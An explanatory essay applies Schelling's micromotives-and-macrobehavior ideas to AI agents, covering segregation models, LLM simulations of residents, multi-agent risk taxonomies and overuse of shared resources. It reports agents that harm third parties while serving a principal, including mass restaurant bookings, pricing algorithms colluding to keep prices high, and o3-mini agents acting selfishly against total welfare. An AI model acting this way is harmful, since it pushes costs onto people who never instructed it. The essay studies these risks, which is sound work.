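# Micromotives and macrobehavior: how reasonable choices by AI agents can add up to results nobody wanted

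## Individual motives and collective results

The terms "micromotives" and "macrobehavior" come from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who made them the title of a 1978 book. A micromotive is what an individual chooser wants and responds to, such as a preference, an instruction or a profit. Macrobehavior is the pattern that results when many individual choices interact. Schelling collected cases in which each person chooses sensibly, or at least harmlessly, but together they produce a result that none of them chose. AI researchers have since studied the same problem in AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions to carry out a task, such as booking a table or negotiating a price.

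### Why wishes do not add up

The difficulty starts because people respond to one another. Athenarium's *Contingent behavior* summarises Schelling's example of a lecture hall where each student may want to sit near the lecturer but not in front of everybody else. Each student looks at where the others are before sitting down, so the crowd can end up at the back with the front rows empty, although nobody wanted an empty front. Schelling (1978) explained in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* that, more generally, a person may be reacting to a number that is itself the sum of similar people's reactions, and each reaction becomes part of everyone else's surroundings. How well people adapt to those surroundings is a separate matter from how good the surroundings they jointly create are.

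Unplanned results can be excellent. Schelling pointed out in his 1978 book that no ant knows whether the colony has too few foragers or too many, yet the colony feeds and repairs itself. According to *Tipping Points*, a text on Schelling from the Santa Fe Institute's press, David Hume and Adam Smith thought that markets and legal systems could arise in a similar way, and that these unplanned systems often worked better than designed ones. Schelling's examples show that the same process can also settle into a result nobody likes.

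The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that knowing what the participants want and believe is in most cases not enough to explain what a crowd does, because one also needs a model of how their preferences interact. Schelling (1971) warned against the reverse inference, since an aggregate pattern usually does not reveal the motives behind it. If a population of AI agents produces a bad result, then, it doesn't follow that any one of them had a bad goal.

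### A dilemma in numbers

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with ice hockey. After Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a stick, one player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish to skate without a helmet, but that he did so because the others did. He said nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Another player, Don Awrey, announced that he would wear a helmet from then on, but Schelling noted that Boston television viewers knew he did not. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) adds that players who choose not to wear helmets almost always vote for a helmet rule in secret ballots.

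An example with two players and made-up numbers can show the structure. If both wear helmets, each gets 3 points. Many players believed that a helmet put them at a disadvantage, so in this example a bareheaded player gains 2 points against a helmeted rival, who loses 2. Any bareheaded player also loses 1 point for the risk of injury. In each cell below, A's points come first.

| | B wears a helmet | B goes bareheaded |
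|---|---|---|
| **A wears a helmet** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes bareheaded** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 point more by going bareheaded, with 4 points instead of 3 if B wears a helmet (left column) and 2 instead of 1 if B doesn't (right column). Going bareheaded is therefore a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is best for the chooser whatever the others do. It is also B's dominant strategy, so both go bareheaded and get 2 points each. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own, since a player who put on a helmet alone would fall from 2 points to 1. The *social optimum*, the set of choices with the highest total for all participants, is for both to wear helmets, which gives a total of 6 points rather than 4.

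Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It involves an *externality*, a harm or benefit of a choice that falls on someone other than the chooser. Taking off the helmet gives a player 1 point and takes 2 from the rival, whatever the rival does. Schelling defined the dilemma as a choice whose effects on oneself and on the other are opposite, with the effect on the other being larger. His 1978 book treats an equilibrium as only a resting point, and gives the example of a hanged man's body once it stops swinging.

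With more than two participants, a partial remedy is possible. Schelling defined *k* as the size of the smallest group that gains by restraining itself while everybody else carries on as before. Suppose that each of ten fishing boats can hold back, and that doing so loses the boat 1 and gives each of the other nine 0.3. If four boats hold back, each gets 3 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.1, which is worse than if none had. If five boats agree to hold back, each gets 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2, so *k* is 5. The other five boats get 1.5 each, and a member that quits the pact goes from 0.2 to 1.2, so the pact is hard to keep even though all ten boats are better off with it.

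Some bad equilibria, however, can be fixed without enforcement. *Incentives and Collective Behavior*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania, lists another of Schelling's examples, holiday cards. People send cards to those they expect to get one from, and no individual can end the custom even though everybody hates it. If all the senders stopped together, none would have a reason to start again. Schelling distinguished situations like this, where people are in the worse of two equilibria and need only switch together, from situations like the helmets, where the better outcome will not last without enforcement or some way to make each choice depend on the others. Both are *collective action failures*, in which individually sensible choices leave all or most participants worse off than another available set of choices would.

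### Three kinds of unintended result

In a dilemma like the one with the helmets, every participant ends up worse off. This requires each choice to harm others more than it benefits the participant who makes it. Overuse of a shared fishery has this form, and Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow all the drivers down, is related.

Sorting is different, because the participants may each act on a mild preference and still form a pattern that few of them prefer. Schelling's famous example is residential segregation, but the same thing can happen in an office. Suppose an office has ten skilled employees, and all but Ann want a minimum number of skilled colleagues. The second employee wants nine, the third eight, and so on down to the tenth, who wants one. Everybody has nine, so everybody stays. Then Ann moves to another city. The others now have eight skilled colleagues each, so the one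 who wanted nine resigns. That leaves seven each, so the one who wanted eight resigns, and this continues until all ten have gone. If the third employee had wanted only seven colleagues instead of eight, the departures would have stopped after two, and eight people would have stayed. The two offices would look almost identical in a survey of the staff, which illustrates Granovetter's point that groups with nearly the same preferences can produce very different results. This process depends on people having a threshold at which they act and being free to move, because each move changes the numbers the others respond to.

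Choices can also coincide and overload a capacity. The University of Pennsylvania slides give Schelling's example of the beach, which people visit when it is empty and avoid when it is full. Suppose a beach has room for 600 people, and each of a town's 1,000 residents goes on half of all days. If they decide independently, about 500 turn up each day, with a standard deviation of about 16, and the beach practically never overflows. If they all follow the same forecast, all 1,000 turn up on half the days and nobody on the others. Each person goes equally often in both cases, but in the second their choices are correlated because they share a source of information. A shared way of thinking can have the same effect.

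Externalities are present in every case, at least in Schelling's broad sense that one person's choice matters to another. But sorting and overload each require something more, and a remedy for one problem may not help with another. Compulsory helmets solve the hockey players' problem, but a rule that made everybody behave alike would make the problem at the beach worse.

### Agents that act for separate principals

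An AI agent usually acts for a person or organisation, called its *principal*. Much research on AI safety concerns alignment, which in its narrow sense means that a system acts according to its principal's values and preferences. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that this kind of alignment is not enough once agents interact. According to the report, capable agents that each serve their principal faithfully could still produce disastrous outcomes together, even when their objectives are very similar.

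In their most everyday example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. The user gains a little freedom, and the assistant has done its job well. If every diner has such an assistant, the restaurants are fully booked in the morning and have empty tables at night. This harms the restaurants and other diners, none of whom instructed the assistant. If only one assistant held back, its user would be worse off, like the lone helmet-wearer above, who gets 1 point instead of 2. Some writers use "alignment" to mean that a system must do what is good, not merely what its principal prefers. An assistant that met this standard would consider the other diners' losses, but as long as the other assistants did not, its restraint would mostly free up tables for them to book.

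Anyone could always have booked every restaurant table in town by telephone, but it was too tedious. Hammond and colleagues observe that many social processes work only because of physical limits on how many people there are and how much each can do. An externality that was harmless at human speed may become harmful when causing it takes almost no effort.

The report classifies failures by the agents' goals. *Conflict* is any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could be changed to help one agent without hurting any other. It covers the restaurants, as well as wars, lawsuits and depleted fisheries. *Miscoordination* is failure among agents that want the same thing. *Collusion* is cooperation that the rest of us do not want, as when pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high. Whether the overall result is good therefore depends on whose interests are counted. Schelling had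 already noted that the people who overcome their dilemma may be racketeers enforcing a code of silence or firms organising a monopoly.

In the report's small experiment on miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The clash was built into the design and the models are old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this would happen on real roads. But they do show that agents that are each competent in their own setting can still produce a bad result together. They also show that similarity sometimes helps, since drivers need to choose alike, unlike beachgoers,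 who need to choose differently.

Many AI agents may be very similar to one another. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so Hammond and colleagues expect a great many agents to be built on a small number of models. Those agents would share the models' flaws and biases and might fail at the same time.

Correlated mistakes can make a lending market unfair even when each lender is fair by a standard test. *Artificial Social Intelligence*, by Tennenholtz and Madmon, describes work by Gradwohl and colleagues on markets where every lender satisfies equal opportunity, which requires a lender to approve creditworthy applicants at the same rate in every group. Suppose two lenders each approve 80% of creditworthy applicants from both groups. If their mistakes are independent for the first group, both lenders reject only 4% of its creditworthy applicants, and the other 96% can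 get a loan. If the lenders make the same mistakes about the second group, only 80% can. The market as a whole then fails the test that each lender passes. In experiments on real and synthetic loan data, Gradwohl and colleagues found large violations, although these shrank as the datasets grew and disappeared in one of the four experiments.

Most of what Hammond and colleagues describe had not happened when they wrote in early 2025, so their taxonomy is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how likely it is. They called populations of advanced agents rare. They also chose to say almost nothing about the possible benefits, such as agents monitoring agreements or finding compromises that people miss.

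Schelling's mechanisms were about people, who get tired of telephoning and find it expensive to move house. Results about people don't carry over to AI agents just because the situations look alike. Each mechanism requires certain conditions, and one has to check whether AI agents acting for separate principals meet them. The restaurant problem requires that diners can make reservations with almost no effort or expense, and that those reservations keep other people from getting a table. Assistants meet the first condition better than people ever did. A late cancellation fee would remove that condition without any change to the assistants.

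## Schelling's segregation model, with people and with language models

Residential segregation is the separation of groups, such as black and white Americans, into different neighbourhoods. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) asked how much of it could result from the separate choices of households that each care somewhat about who their neighbours are. In his model, two groups of people live on a grid with some empty squares. A person is content if the share of neighbours in the surrounding squares who belong to their own group is at least a certain threshold. A discontented person moves to the nearest empty square that meets the threshold, and this continues until nobody wants to move.

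### Nine squares in a row

A single row of nine squares is enough to show how the process works. Five squares hold people from group X, three hold people from group O, and one is empty. Each person has at most two neighbours, one on either side, and wants at least half of them to be from their own group. A person with no neighbours is content.

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
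| **Start** | X | X | O | X | X | O | O | – | X |
| **After the first move** | X | X | – | X | X | O | O | O | X |
| **After the second move** | X | X | X | X | X | O | O | O | – |

At the start, only the O in square 3 is discontented, because both neighbours are Xs. This O moves to square 8, between an O and an X. The X in square 9, who was content with no neighbours, now has only an O next door, and so moves to the empty square 3. Everyone is then content. The number of mixed pairs of adjacent people has fallen from three of six to one of seven, although everyone would have been content with one neighbour from each group.

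Each move changes two neighbourhoods. The mover's old neighbours may lose someone from their own group, and some of the new neighbours gain someone from the other group. People move to places where their own group is already well represented, which makes those places more attractive to that group and less attractive to the other. Nobody in the model anticipates the others' moves.

Schelling tried his model on a random line of 35 stars and 35 zeros, each representing a person. Everyone wanted at least half of their eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, to be of their own kind. Those who were discontented moved by squeezing in between others, not by moving to empty squares. At first 26 of the 70 were discontented. Their moves left eight others discontented, and after those eight had moved, everyone was content. The line now consisted of six solid blocks of about 12 people each. On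 average 81.5% of a person's neighbours were of the same kind, and 30 of the 70 had no neighbours of the other kind. Everyone would also have been content if the stars and zeros had alternated.

### How the threshold matters

For the two-dimensional version, Schelling used a board with 208 squares and left about a third of them empty. A person's neighbours were the people in the eight surrounding squares. With a threshold of one half, 43 of the 138 people were discontented in the random starting arrangement. In one run, the share of neighbours from the same group rose from about half to about four-fifths, and the share of people with no neighbours from the other group rose from 10% to 40%. When Schelling moved people in a different order, two-thirds ended up with no neighbours from the other group.

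When people wanted only about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, they ended up with fewer than 1.5 neighbours from their own group for each one from the other, compared with more than four when they wanted half. Schelling gave three reasons why segregation rises so steeply as the threshold goes from about 35% to 50%, and their effects compound. With a higher threshold, more people are discontented at the start, each of them moves to a place with more of their own group, and each move causes more previously content people to leave.

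Schelling did all this by hand and called his samples too small for serious generalisation. Cheng, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Observing Micromotives and Macrobehavior of Large Language Models*, ran the ordinary model on a computer before introducing language models. They placed 360 simulated people on a grid of 400 squares, and those who were discontented moved to a random empty square. With a threshold of 0.375, the average share of neighbours from the same group rose from 51% to 77%, and with a threshold of 0.5 it rose to 87%. With a very high threshold it reached only 53%, because people rarely found a satisfactory place and kept moving at random. A very intolerant population can therefore look better integrated than a moderate one, which is another reason not to infer people's motives from the pattern.

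Segregation doesn't require anybody to dislike the other group, either. In one of Schelling's variations, people wanted three neighbours like themselves in the eight surrounding squares and didn't care whether the other five were empty or occupied by the other group. Just over 75% of neighbours were still from the same group, and 38% of people had no neighbours from the other group.

Schelling also tried preferences for integration, where people wanted neither too few nor too many neighbours like themselves. Reaching equilibrium took many more moves, and more people could not find a place that suited them. Where one group was a minority, its members sometimes ended up in long lines, which let more of the majority live next to them.

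### Rents, and people who prefer mixed areas

For a long time, most findings about Schelling's model came from simulations. According to American Scientist (2013), it was unclear how the degree of segregation depended on people's intolerance, or whether the system would always settle down. *A Dynamic Model of Residential Segregation* (Zhang, 2004) gives a proof for a modified version, which adds rents that rise with the number of occupied homes nearby and lets people make occasional mistakes. All households have the same income. Black households care only about rent, while white households also value each white neighbour at a small amount, *p*.

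Suppose a white household and a black household swap homes, and the white household gains three white neighbours. One household's rent rises by as much as the other's falls, so together they gain 3*p*. However small *p* is, this swap makes the pair better off, and the reverse swap would make them worse off. Households are more likely to make moves that benefit them than moves that don't. Zhang proved that if mistakes are rare and few homes are empty, even a slight preference among white households alone leads them to live close together nearly all the time in the long run. They also pay higher rents than black households for equivalent homes, and most of the vacancies are in black areas.

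This result is not necessarily a collective action failure. In Zhang's model, a move that benefits the mover benefits the other households, taken together, by the same amount, and segregation gives the highest total utility. Zhang warned against reading too much into this, because it depends on the simple form of the preferences. When he made each neighbour's value vary with the number of neighbours, simulations still produced segregation, but it was no longer the best outcome.

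The failure is clearest when people want integration. In another paper from 2004, *Residential Segregation in an All-Integrationist World*, Zhang found that segregation can emerge and persist even if everybody prefers a neighbourhood split evenly between the two groups. Romans Pancs and Nicolaas Vriend (2007) also showed that people who all strictly prefer perfect integration may end up segregated when each chooses the best home available.

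This can happen, for example, when people who cannot have an even split would rather be in the majority than in the minority. Suppose that one neighbourhood has drifted to 60% white and another to 40%. A white household in the second neighbourhood would prefer the first, and a black household in the first would prefer the second. If they trade places, both neighbourhoods move further from the even split they would all prefer.

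### Tipping points

Schelling's 1971 paper also has a model of a neighbourhood with fixed borders, usually called the bounded-neighbourhood model. Everyone inside responds to the same overall mix, but some people are more tolerant than others. This can produce *tipping*, a self-reinforcing change that starts once one group's share of the population passes a threshold.

In a made-up example, white households once occupied all 100 homes in a neighbourhood, and black families now buy every home that comes up for sale. All the original white households would accept up to 10 black households. Each additional black household exceeds the limit of two more of the original households. The least tolerant white households sell first.

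With 15 black households, ten of the original white households would want to leave. But 15 have already sold, including those ten, so nobody else sells. With 25 black households, 30 of the original white households would want to leave but only 25 have sold, so another five sell. That makes 30 black households, which is too many for 40 of the original white ones, so ten more sell. The number of black households then rises from 40 to 60 to 100.

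The tipping point is 20 black households, where the number who want to leave equals the number who have already left. A neighbourhood with 19 black households stays mixed, but one with 21 loses all its white residents, even though the most tolerant white households would have stayed in a neighbourhood that was more than half black.

Schelling considered a case where people in either group will live as a minority if their group makes up at least 25% of the neighbourhood. Neighbourhoods where each group has between 25% and 75% of the population then stay mixed, and all others lose their minority. Those who leave may move to a neighbourhood where their group is the majority, which can push the minority there below 25% and cause it to leave too.

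Once the two groups live completely apart, nobody wants to be the first to move into the other group's area, even if a large enough group could move there together and all be content. As with the holiday cards, a coordinated change could last without enforcement.

David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein found evidence of tipping in real cities in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (2008). Using US census data from 1970 to 2000, they looked for a minority share at which the growth of a neighbourhood's white population changed suddenly. They found one in most cities, ranging from 5% to 20%. The tipping points were higher in cities where white residents had more tolerant attitudes, as one would expect if preferences matter.

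### Possible causes and actual causes

Even so, American cities didn't necessarily become segregated in this way. In *The Schelling Model* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi called the model extremely beautiful but said it had "absolutely nothing to do" with the origins of racial segregation in America. White Americans used discriminatory prices, restrictive covenants and open hostility to keep black families out of white neighbourhoods, especially in the first half of the twentieth century. Zhang acknowledged this and did not expect his own result to hold under those conditions. Schelling had deliberately left out organised discrimination and the separation of rich from poor, and wrote that on some grounds his own topic, segregation through individual choices, might deserve only third place behind them.

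The usual reply is that the model was meant to show that segregation could arise from preferences, not that it did. That still refutes the idea that a highly segregated city must be full of people who insist on segregation. It also gives a reason to doubt that segregation will disappear once its original cause is gone. Schelling suggested that even if black and white Americans had equal incomes, people's awareness of colour might maintain a pattern that differences in income had started.

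Zhang started a simulation from a typical residential pattern of the 1960s, because the Fair Housing Act banned racial discrimination in the housing market in that decade. His model generated changes in segregation, rents and vacancies that were broadly consistent with those of the following four decades. This is some support for the model as an explanation of why segregation persisted, but other processes could have produced the same trends. The simulation also doesn't explain how the 1960s pattern arose.

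 The reply succeeds as a defence of the model, but it also limits what a simulation can prove, including a simulation with language models.

### Language models as residents

Cheng and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with ratings from language models. They told each model that it belonged to a group, such as the old, and how many of the eight surrounding squares held members of that group. The model then rated two answers from 0 to 10, one that it wanted to move and one that it did not. The researchers averaged ten ratings of each answer and calculated the willingness to move as *e*^*y* / (*e*^*y* + *e*^*n*), where *y* is the average for moving and *n* the average for staying. If *y* is 6 and *n* is 5, the willingness is 0.73. They did this for age, gender, race and religion, and used the results to run the simulation.

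All the models produced substantial segregation, including those that did well on LangBiTe, an ordinary set of bias tests. GPT-4o scored 91% for gender on LangBiTe and the older GPT-3.5 only 42%, where a higher score means less bias. In the segregation experiment, their scores for gender were almost identical, at 0.291 and 0.294. Cheng and colleagues concluded that removing bias from language models may not be enough to prevent segregation if many people follow the models' suggestions.

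The design weakens this conclusion. The prompt stated that satisfaction was higher with many neighbours from the same group and lower with many from the other, so the researchers supplied the preference themselves. When they left out this rule and asked GPT-3.5 and a small model called MiniCPM whether they wanted to move, the answers were more or less random and led to no meaningful segregation. The researchers regarded this as a failure of the prompt, but it could equally mean that these models had no strong preference about their neighbours unless the prompt gave them one.

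The test of bias reduction has a similar problem. Cheng and colleagues compared two versions each of two small models, MiniCPM and MAP-Neo. One version of each had extra training on pairs of better and worse answers, which the researchers expected to make it less biased. They say that higher scores on their scale mean less bias, although one of their captions says the opposite. The extra training raised MiniCPM's average score from 0.268 to 0.305 and MAP-Neo's from 0.299 to 0.306, but both models' scores for gender fell. These changes are small and inconsistent, and all the models were following the same instruction to prefer their own group. We can therefore learn little from them about what would happen if the preference itself became much weaker, which makes a great difference in Schelling's original model.

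In another simulation, some people followed GPT-4o's advice and the rest moved or stayed at random. When everyone followed the advice, segregation was high. It fell as more people chose at random, and was back at its starting level once about 60% did. The researchers described this as a tipping point at 40% adoption. The 40% figure can't be used to predict what would happen in a real city, because people who ignore a chatbot have their own preferences about where to live, which may be stronger or weaker than the model's, while random moves break up clusters whatever the advice is.

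### A crowding version that tests altruism

*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) describes an experiment with no separate groups, in which residents cared about how crowded their block was. The residents were 225 AI agents that used a large language model to make decisions, and they lived in nine blocks with room for 50 each. An agent's utility was highest, at 1, when its block was half full. It fell to 0.5 in a full block and to 0 as a block emptied, so agents preferred a block slightly over half full to one slightly under.

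Suppose one block has 20 residents, each with a utility of 0.8, and another has 30, each with a utility of 0.9. A resident who moves from the first to the second gets 0.88, a gain of 0.08. But the 19 who stay drop to 0.76, and the 30 in the other block drop to 0.88, so the others lose 1.36 in total. The next resident has an even stronger reason to leave. If these were the only two blocks, all 50 people would end up in one of them with a utility of 0.5 each, although they could have had 1 each by dividing evenly.

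The researchers told the agents to consider both their own utility and the total utility, but not how to weigh them. Agents using OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini reached about 86% of the highest possible total, while those using Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 100%. More than half of the actions by agents using o3-mini reduced the total while helping, or at least not harming, the agent that took them, and none were altruistic. With Gemini, 54% of actions raised the total without benefiting the agent that took them, and usually lowered that agent's own utility.

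A public message board also improved o1-mini's result from 86% to 93%, but it made almost no difference to o3-mini's total. The most popular message among the o1-mini agents asked everyone to keep densities balanced by staying where they were.

Li and colleagues interpret these differences as inherently egoistic or altruistic tendencies. The prompt asked all the models to care about the total, so a more cautious reading is that they understood an ambiguous instruction differently. An agent that books or buys something for a principal normally has no such instruction. Still, the experiment shows that the same environment can produce a good or bad collective result depending on how agents weigh other people's losses.

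### One language-model agent among ordinary ones

The most recent of the three experiments gave the language model a much smaller role. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) put a single language-model agent into an otherwise ordinary Schelling simulation. Its neighbours described themselves with the sentence "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful", depending on their group. The language model had to decide which neighbours were similar to its agent and count them with a software tool. The ordinary rules then determined whether the agent was content and where it moved.

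The researchers tested four sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of models that can run on a laptop, on this task. The two smallest sometimes put neighbours in the wrong group or got stuck, while the two larger ones passed every test. In the full simulation, the share of contented agents rose from about 65% to nearly 100% within 60 steps, with or without the language model. Twenty runs took about 2 seconds without it and 8,917 seconds with it.

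Blando and colleagues concluded that the language model did not change the dynamics, but their experiment could not have detected a small effect. The grid held about 320 agents, so whether one agent was content could change the overall share of content agents by only about 0.3 percentage points, and the estimates had confidence intervals up to 10 points wide. The experiment also does not show what would happen if all the agents used a language model and made the same mistakes.

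### What AI agents could sort over

In these experiments, language models play residents. An AI agent helping someone find a flat would instead search, recommend and perhaps apply, and the preference about neighbours would belong to the person who will live there. GPT-4o's answers when told that it is an old person surrounded by young people are therefore poor evidence of what it would do for an actual pensioner.

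Agents could still change how people sort themselves by making it easier to search for homes. Schelling found that when members of a small minority could move only a limited distance, they joined small clusters nearby, which grew until everyone was satisfied. When they could move anywhere, they travelled further and formed fewer, larger clusters. A person looking for a flat can inspect only a few neighbourhoods, while an agent could compare every listing in the city. If the model is any guide, this could lead to larger clusters even if nobody's preferences changed. Agents would do little to reduce the cost of moving, though.

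People who have no preference about their neighbours can also end up segregated because of how they find housing. In one of Schelling's examples, professors hear about vacant houses from other professors, and those houses tend to be in neighbourhoods where professors already live. An AI housing agent that bases its recommendations on what similar users chose could have the same effect.

Refusing to consider group membership directly would not necessarily prevent segregation. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every question about race and suggested judging neighbourhoods by safety, amenities and quality of life. But Schelling pointed out that people who choose a neighbourhood for its good schools are also choosing neighbours who care about schools. When such criteria correlate with race or income, they can separate the same groups.

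Agents might also sort themselves when they choose trading partners. Suppose agents from two developers use the same two online marketplaces, and deals go through a little faster between agents from the same developer. Each agent stays in a marketplace only if at least 40% of the other agents there come from its own developer. A marketplace with a 55–45 split is stable, but one with a 65–35 split loses its minority. Those agents switch to the other marketplace, where their arrival may push the other developer's agents below 40% and drive them out. Each marketplace could end up serving only one developer's agents, and their principals would get slightly faster deals but see fewer offers.

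Moving between marketplaces may take an agent almost no effort, so the condition that participants can move is easier to meet than it is for households. The agents would also have to recognise who belongs to which group and care about the mix. Many will not care, because an agent that buys the cheapest printer has no reason to leave a shop over who else is shopping there. Sorting is more plausible where other participants affect the quality of the service, such as on a dating site or in a market where fraud is common.

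None of the three experiments with language models involved agents acting for real principals, so they don't show whether such sorting already happens. To find out, researchers would need records of which agents deal with one another and when they leave. The records would have to show that agents become more likely to leave as the share of their own group falls, even when prices stay the same. Finding agents from the same developer in the same marketplace would not be enough, because they might all have gone there for the same low price.

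## Overuse of shared resources

Unlike sorting, overuse of a shared resource can happen among users who don't care who else is around them, because whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. A *common-pool resource*, such as a fishery or groundwater, is one that many can draw on, that is hard to fence off, and that loses a unit for everyone else whenever someone takes one. A weather forecast is not a common-pool resource, since any number of people can read it without using it up.

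### Gordon's fishery

According to *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024), the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon came to the problem while studying Prince Edward Island's fishing industry for the Canadian government in the summer of 1951. Landings had not risen for years, although the number of fishermen and traps had grown substantially, and the fishermen earned little. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), Gordon argued that overexploitation and similar problems arise because the sea yields no economic rent, meaning no surplus over the cost of catching the fish. A fisherman deciding whether to join a fishery considers the average catch per boat, since that is what he can expect to get, and has no reason to consider how much his boat will add to the total.

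Suppose a boat costs $10,000 a season to run and catches fish worth $40,000, minus $1,000 for every boat in the fishery. With 15 boats, each makes a profit of $15,000, and the total of $225,000 is the highest possible. A 16th boat would still make $14,000, so its owner joins, but this reduces the profit of each of the other 15 boats by $1,000, and the total profit falls. More boats join for the same reason until there are about 30. The fleet then spends $300,000 to catch $300,000 worth of fish.

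### Hardin's pasture

The biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) made the argument famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, using the example of a pasture open to all. A herdsman asks what he would gain by adding one more animal to his herd. He would get all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of nearly 1. The extra grazing causes a loss of 1, but all the herdsmen share it, so he bears only a fraction. He therefore adds the animal, and the other herdsmen do the same.

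With these numbers, the gain and the total damage roughly cancel out. The herdsmen as a group lose only if the damage exceeds the gain. If an animal is worth 1 to its owner and does damage of 3, shared equally by ten herdsmen, the owner still gains 0.7 while the other nine lose 2.7 in total.

Hardin described pollution as the same problem in reverse, where people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. He also argued that the morality of an act depends on the state of the system at the time. A man who killed a bison in the early nineteenth century and ate only its tongue was not being wasteful in any important sense, but someone who did the same when only a few thousand bison were left would be.

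Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that Hardin credited the idea to William Forster Lloyd, who had lectured on it in the 1830s, but did not mention Gordon or Anthony Scott, the economists who usually get credit for the modern theory. Hardin's main concern was population growth, and he wanted people to give up the freedom to have as many children as they liked. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, argues that this led him to misidentify the cause, which is that nobody has the right to exclude others. Growing demand, in Karpoff's view, is neither necessary nor sufficient for the problem. Two fishermen racing each other to the best spot can waste part of a fishery's value even if plenty of fish remain. Hardin did recognise that private property could protect a pasture, so the two accounts overlap. But Karpoff's is more useful for thinking about AI agents, because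 it covers who can exclude whom as well as how many agents there are.

### How much of the value survives

*Game Theory, Alive*, a textbook, gives a standard model for calculating the loss. Several users send data along a shared channel, which gets worse as they send more. Each unit of use is worth 1 minus total use, so the channel becomes worthless when total use reaches 1. The fishery above has the same form if 30 boats count as a total use of 1.

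If total use is *T*, the total value is *T*(1 − *T*). This is highest when *T* is 1/2, where it equals 1/4.

Now suppose each user decides separately. If the others use *Y* in total, a user who takes *x* gets *x*(1 − *Y* − *x*). The factors *x* and 1 − *Y* − *x* add up to 1 − *Y*, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is highest when they are equal. The best choice is therefore *x* = (1 − *Y*)/2, half of what the others leave.

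In equilibrium, all *n* users do this. If each takes *x*, the others together take (*n* − 1)*x*, so 2*x* = 1 − (*n* − 1)*x*, which gives *x* = 1/(*n* + 1). Total use is then *n*/(*n* + 1), and each unit is worth 1/(*n* + 1). Multiplying these gives a total value of *n*/(*n* + 1)². The highest possible value is 1/4, so the users get 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² of the attainable surplus.

| Independent users | Total use | Share of the surplus that survives |
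|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 89% |
| 10 | 91% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 4% |

Two companies sharing the fishery would each run 10 boats and make $100,000, for a total of $200,000 out of a possible $225,000. As the number of users grows, the result approaches Gordon's, where no profit is left. As Hardin explained, an extra unit of use slightly lowers the value of all the units already in use, and a user with a small share of those units bears only a small share of the loss.

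Unlike the hockey players, the users of a shared resource have no dominant strategy, because the best amount for each to take depends on what the others take. This makes restraint even less effective, since the others respond by taking more. If one of the two fishing companies cut its fleet from 10 boats to 8, the other would do best to increase its own to 11. With ten users, if one took less, the other nine would take 90% of what it gave up. Karpoff quotes a 1919 report by two American fisheries biologists on a fish canner in Alaska who tries to conserve the stock: "Whatever he spares for spawning purposes, his competitors will thankfully accept".

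The exact percentages depend on the model's assumptions, including identical users and a value that falls linearly. Karpoff notes that when some producers are more efficient than others, part of the value survives even with open access.

### Counting agents and counting principals

In the formula, *n* is the number of independent decision-makers, which may be much smaller than the number of AI agents. If one company is the only user and manages a thousand agents jointly for its own benefit, they count as one decision-maker, and the company will stop at half the capacity. Scott proposed a sole owner as a solution for fisheries in 1955 for the same reason. If ten companies each manage a hundred agents jointly, 33% of the surplus remains, compared with 0.4% if all thousand agents decide independently.

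Agents that share a principal or a model can still count as many rather than one. If a company tells each of its thousand agents to finish its own task as quickly as possible, and nobody weighs the tasks against one another, the agents count as a thousand and the company harms itself. Similarly, a hundred copies of a model that act for a hundred principals count as a hundred if each considers only its own principal's gain and treats the others' choices as given.

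A principal may even benefit from not coordinating its agents. When ten companies each act as a single user, each gets 3.3% of the attainable surplus. If one company splits its agents into two teams that decide separately, there are 11 users, and the two teams together get 5.6%, because they use more than the company did before and the other nine companies respond by using less. But if all ten companies do this, there are 20 users and each company gets only 1.8%. This is another prisoner's dilemma, although it arises only if the other users notice the extra use and cut back.

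### Resources that regrow

A data channel recovers as soon as the traffic stops, but fish need time to breed. Borah (2026) tested language models with a renewable resource in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*. The pool starts with 120 units. Whatever remains after each round doubles, up to 120, but if fewer than 12 units remain, the pool is permanently lost.

Four users can each take 15 units every round without reducing the pool, because the 60 units they leave double to 120. Over the game's 12 rounds, each would get 180. If they each tried to take 18 instead, the pool would fall to 96 and then 48, and they would empty it in the third round after getting only 48 each.

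A single user who took 18 units while the other three took 15 could also destroy the pool. It would start successive rounds with 120, 114, 102, 78 and 30 units, and run out in the fifth. The shortfall starts small but keeps growing because missing units cannot double. In practice, the others might notice and cut back. But a user who needs the resource only for the first two rounds would lose nothing from the collapse, and an AI agent's principal may well need something only once.

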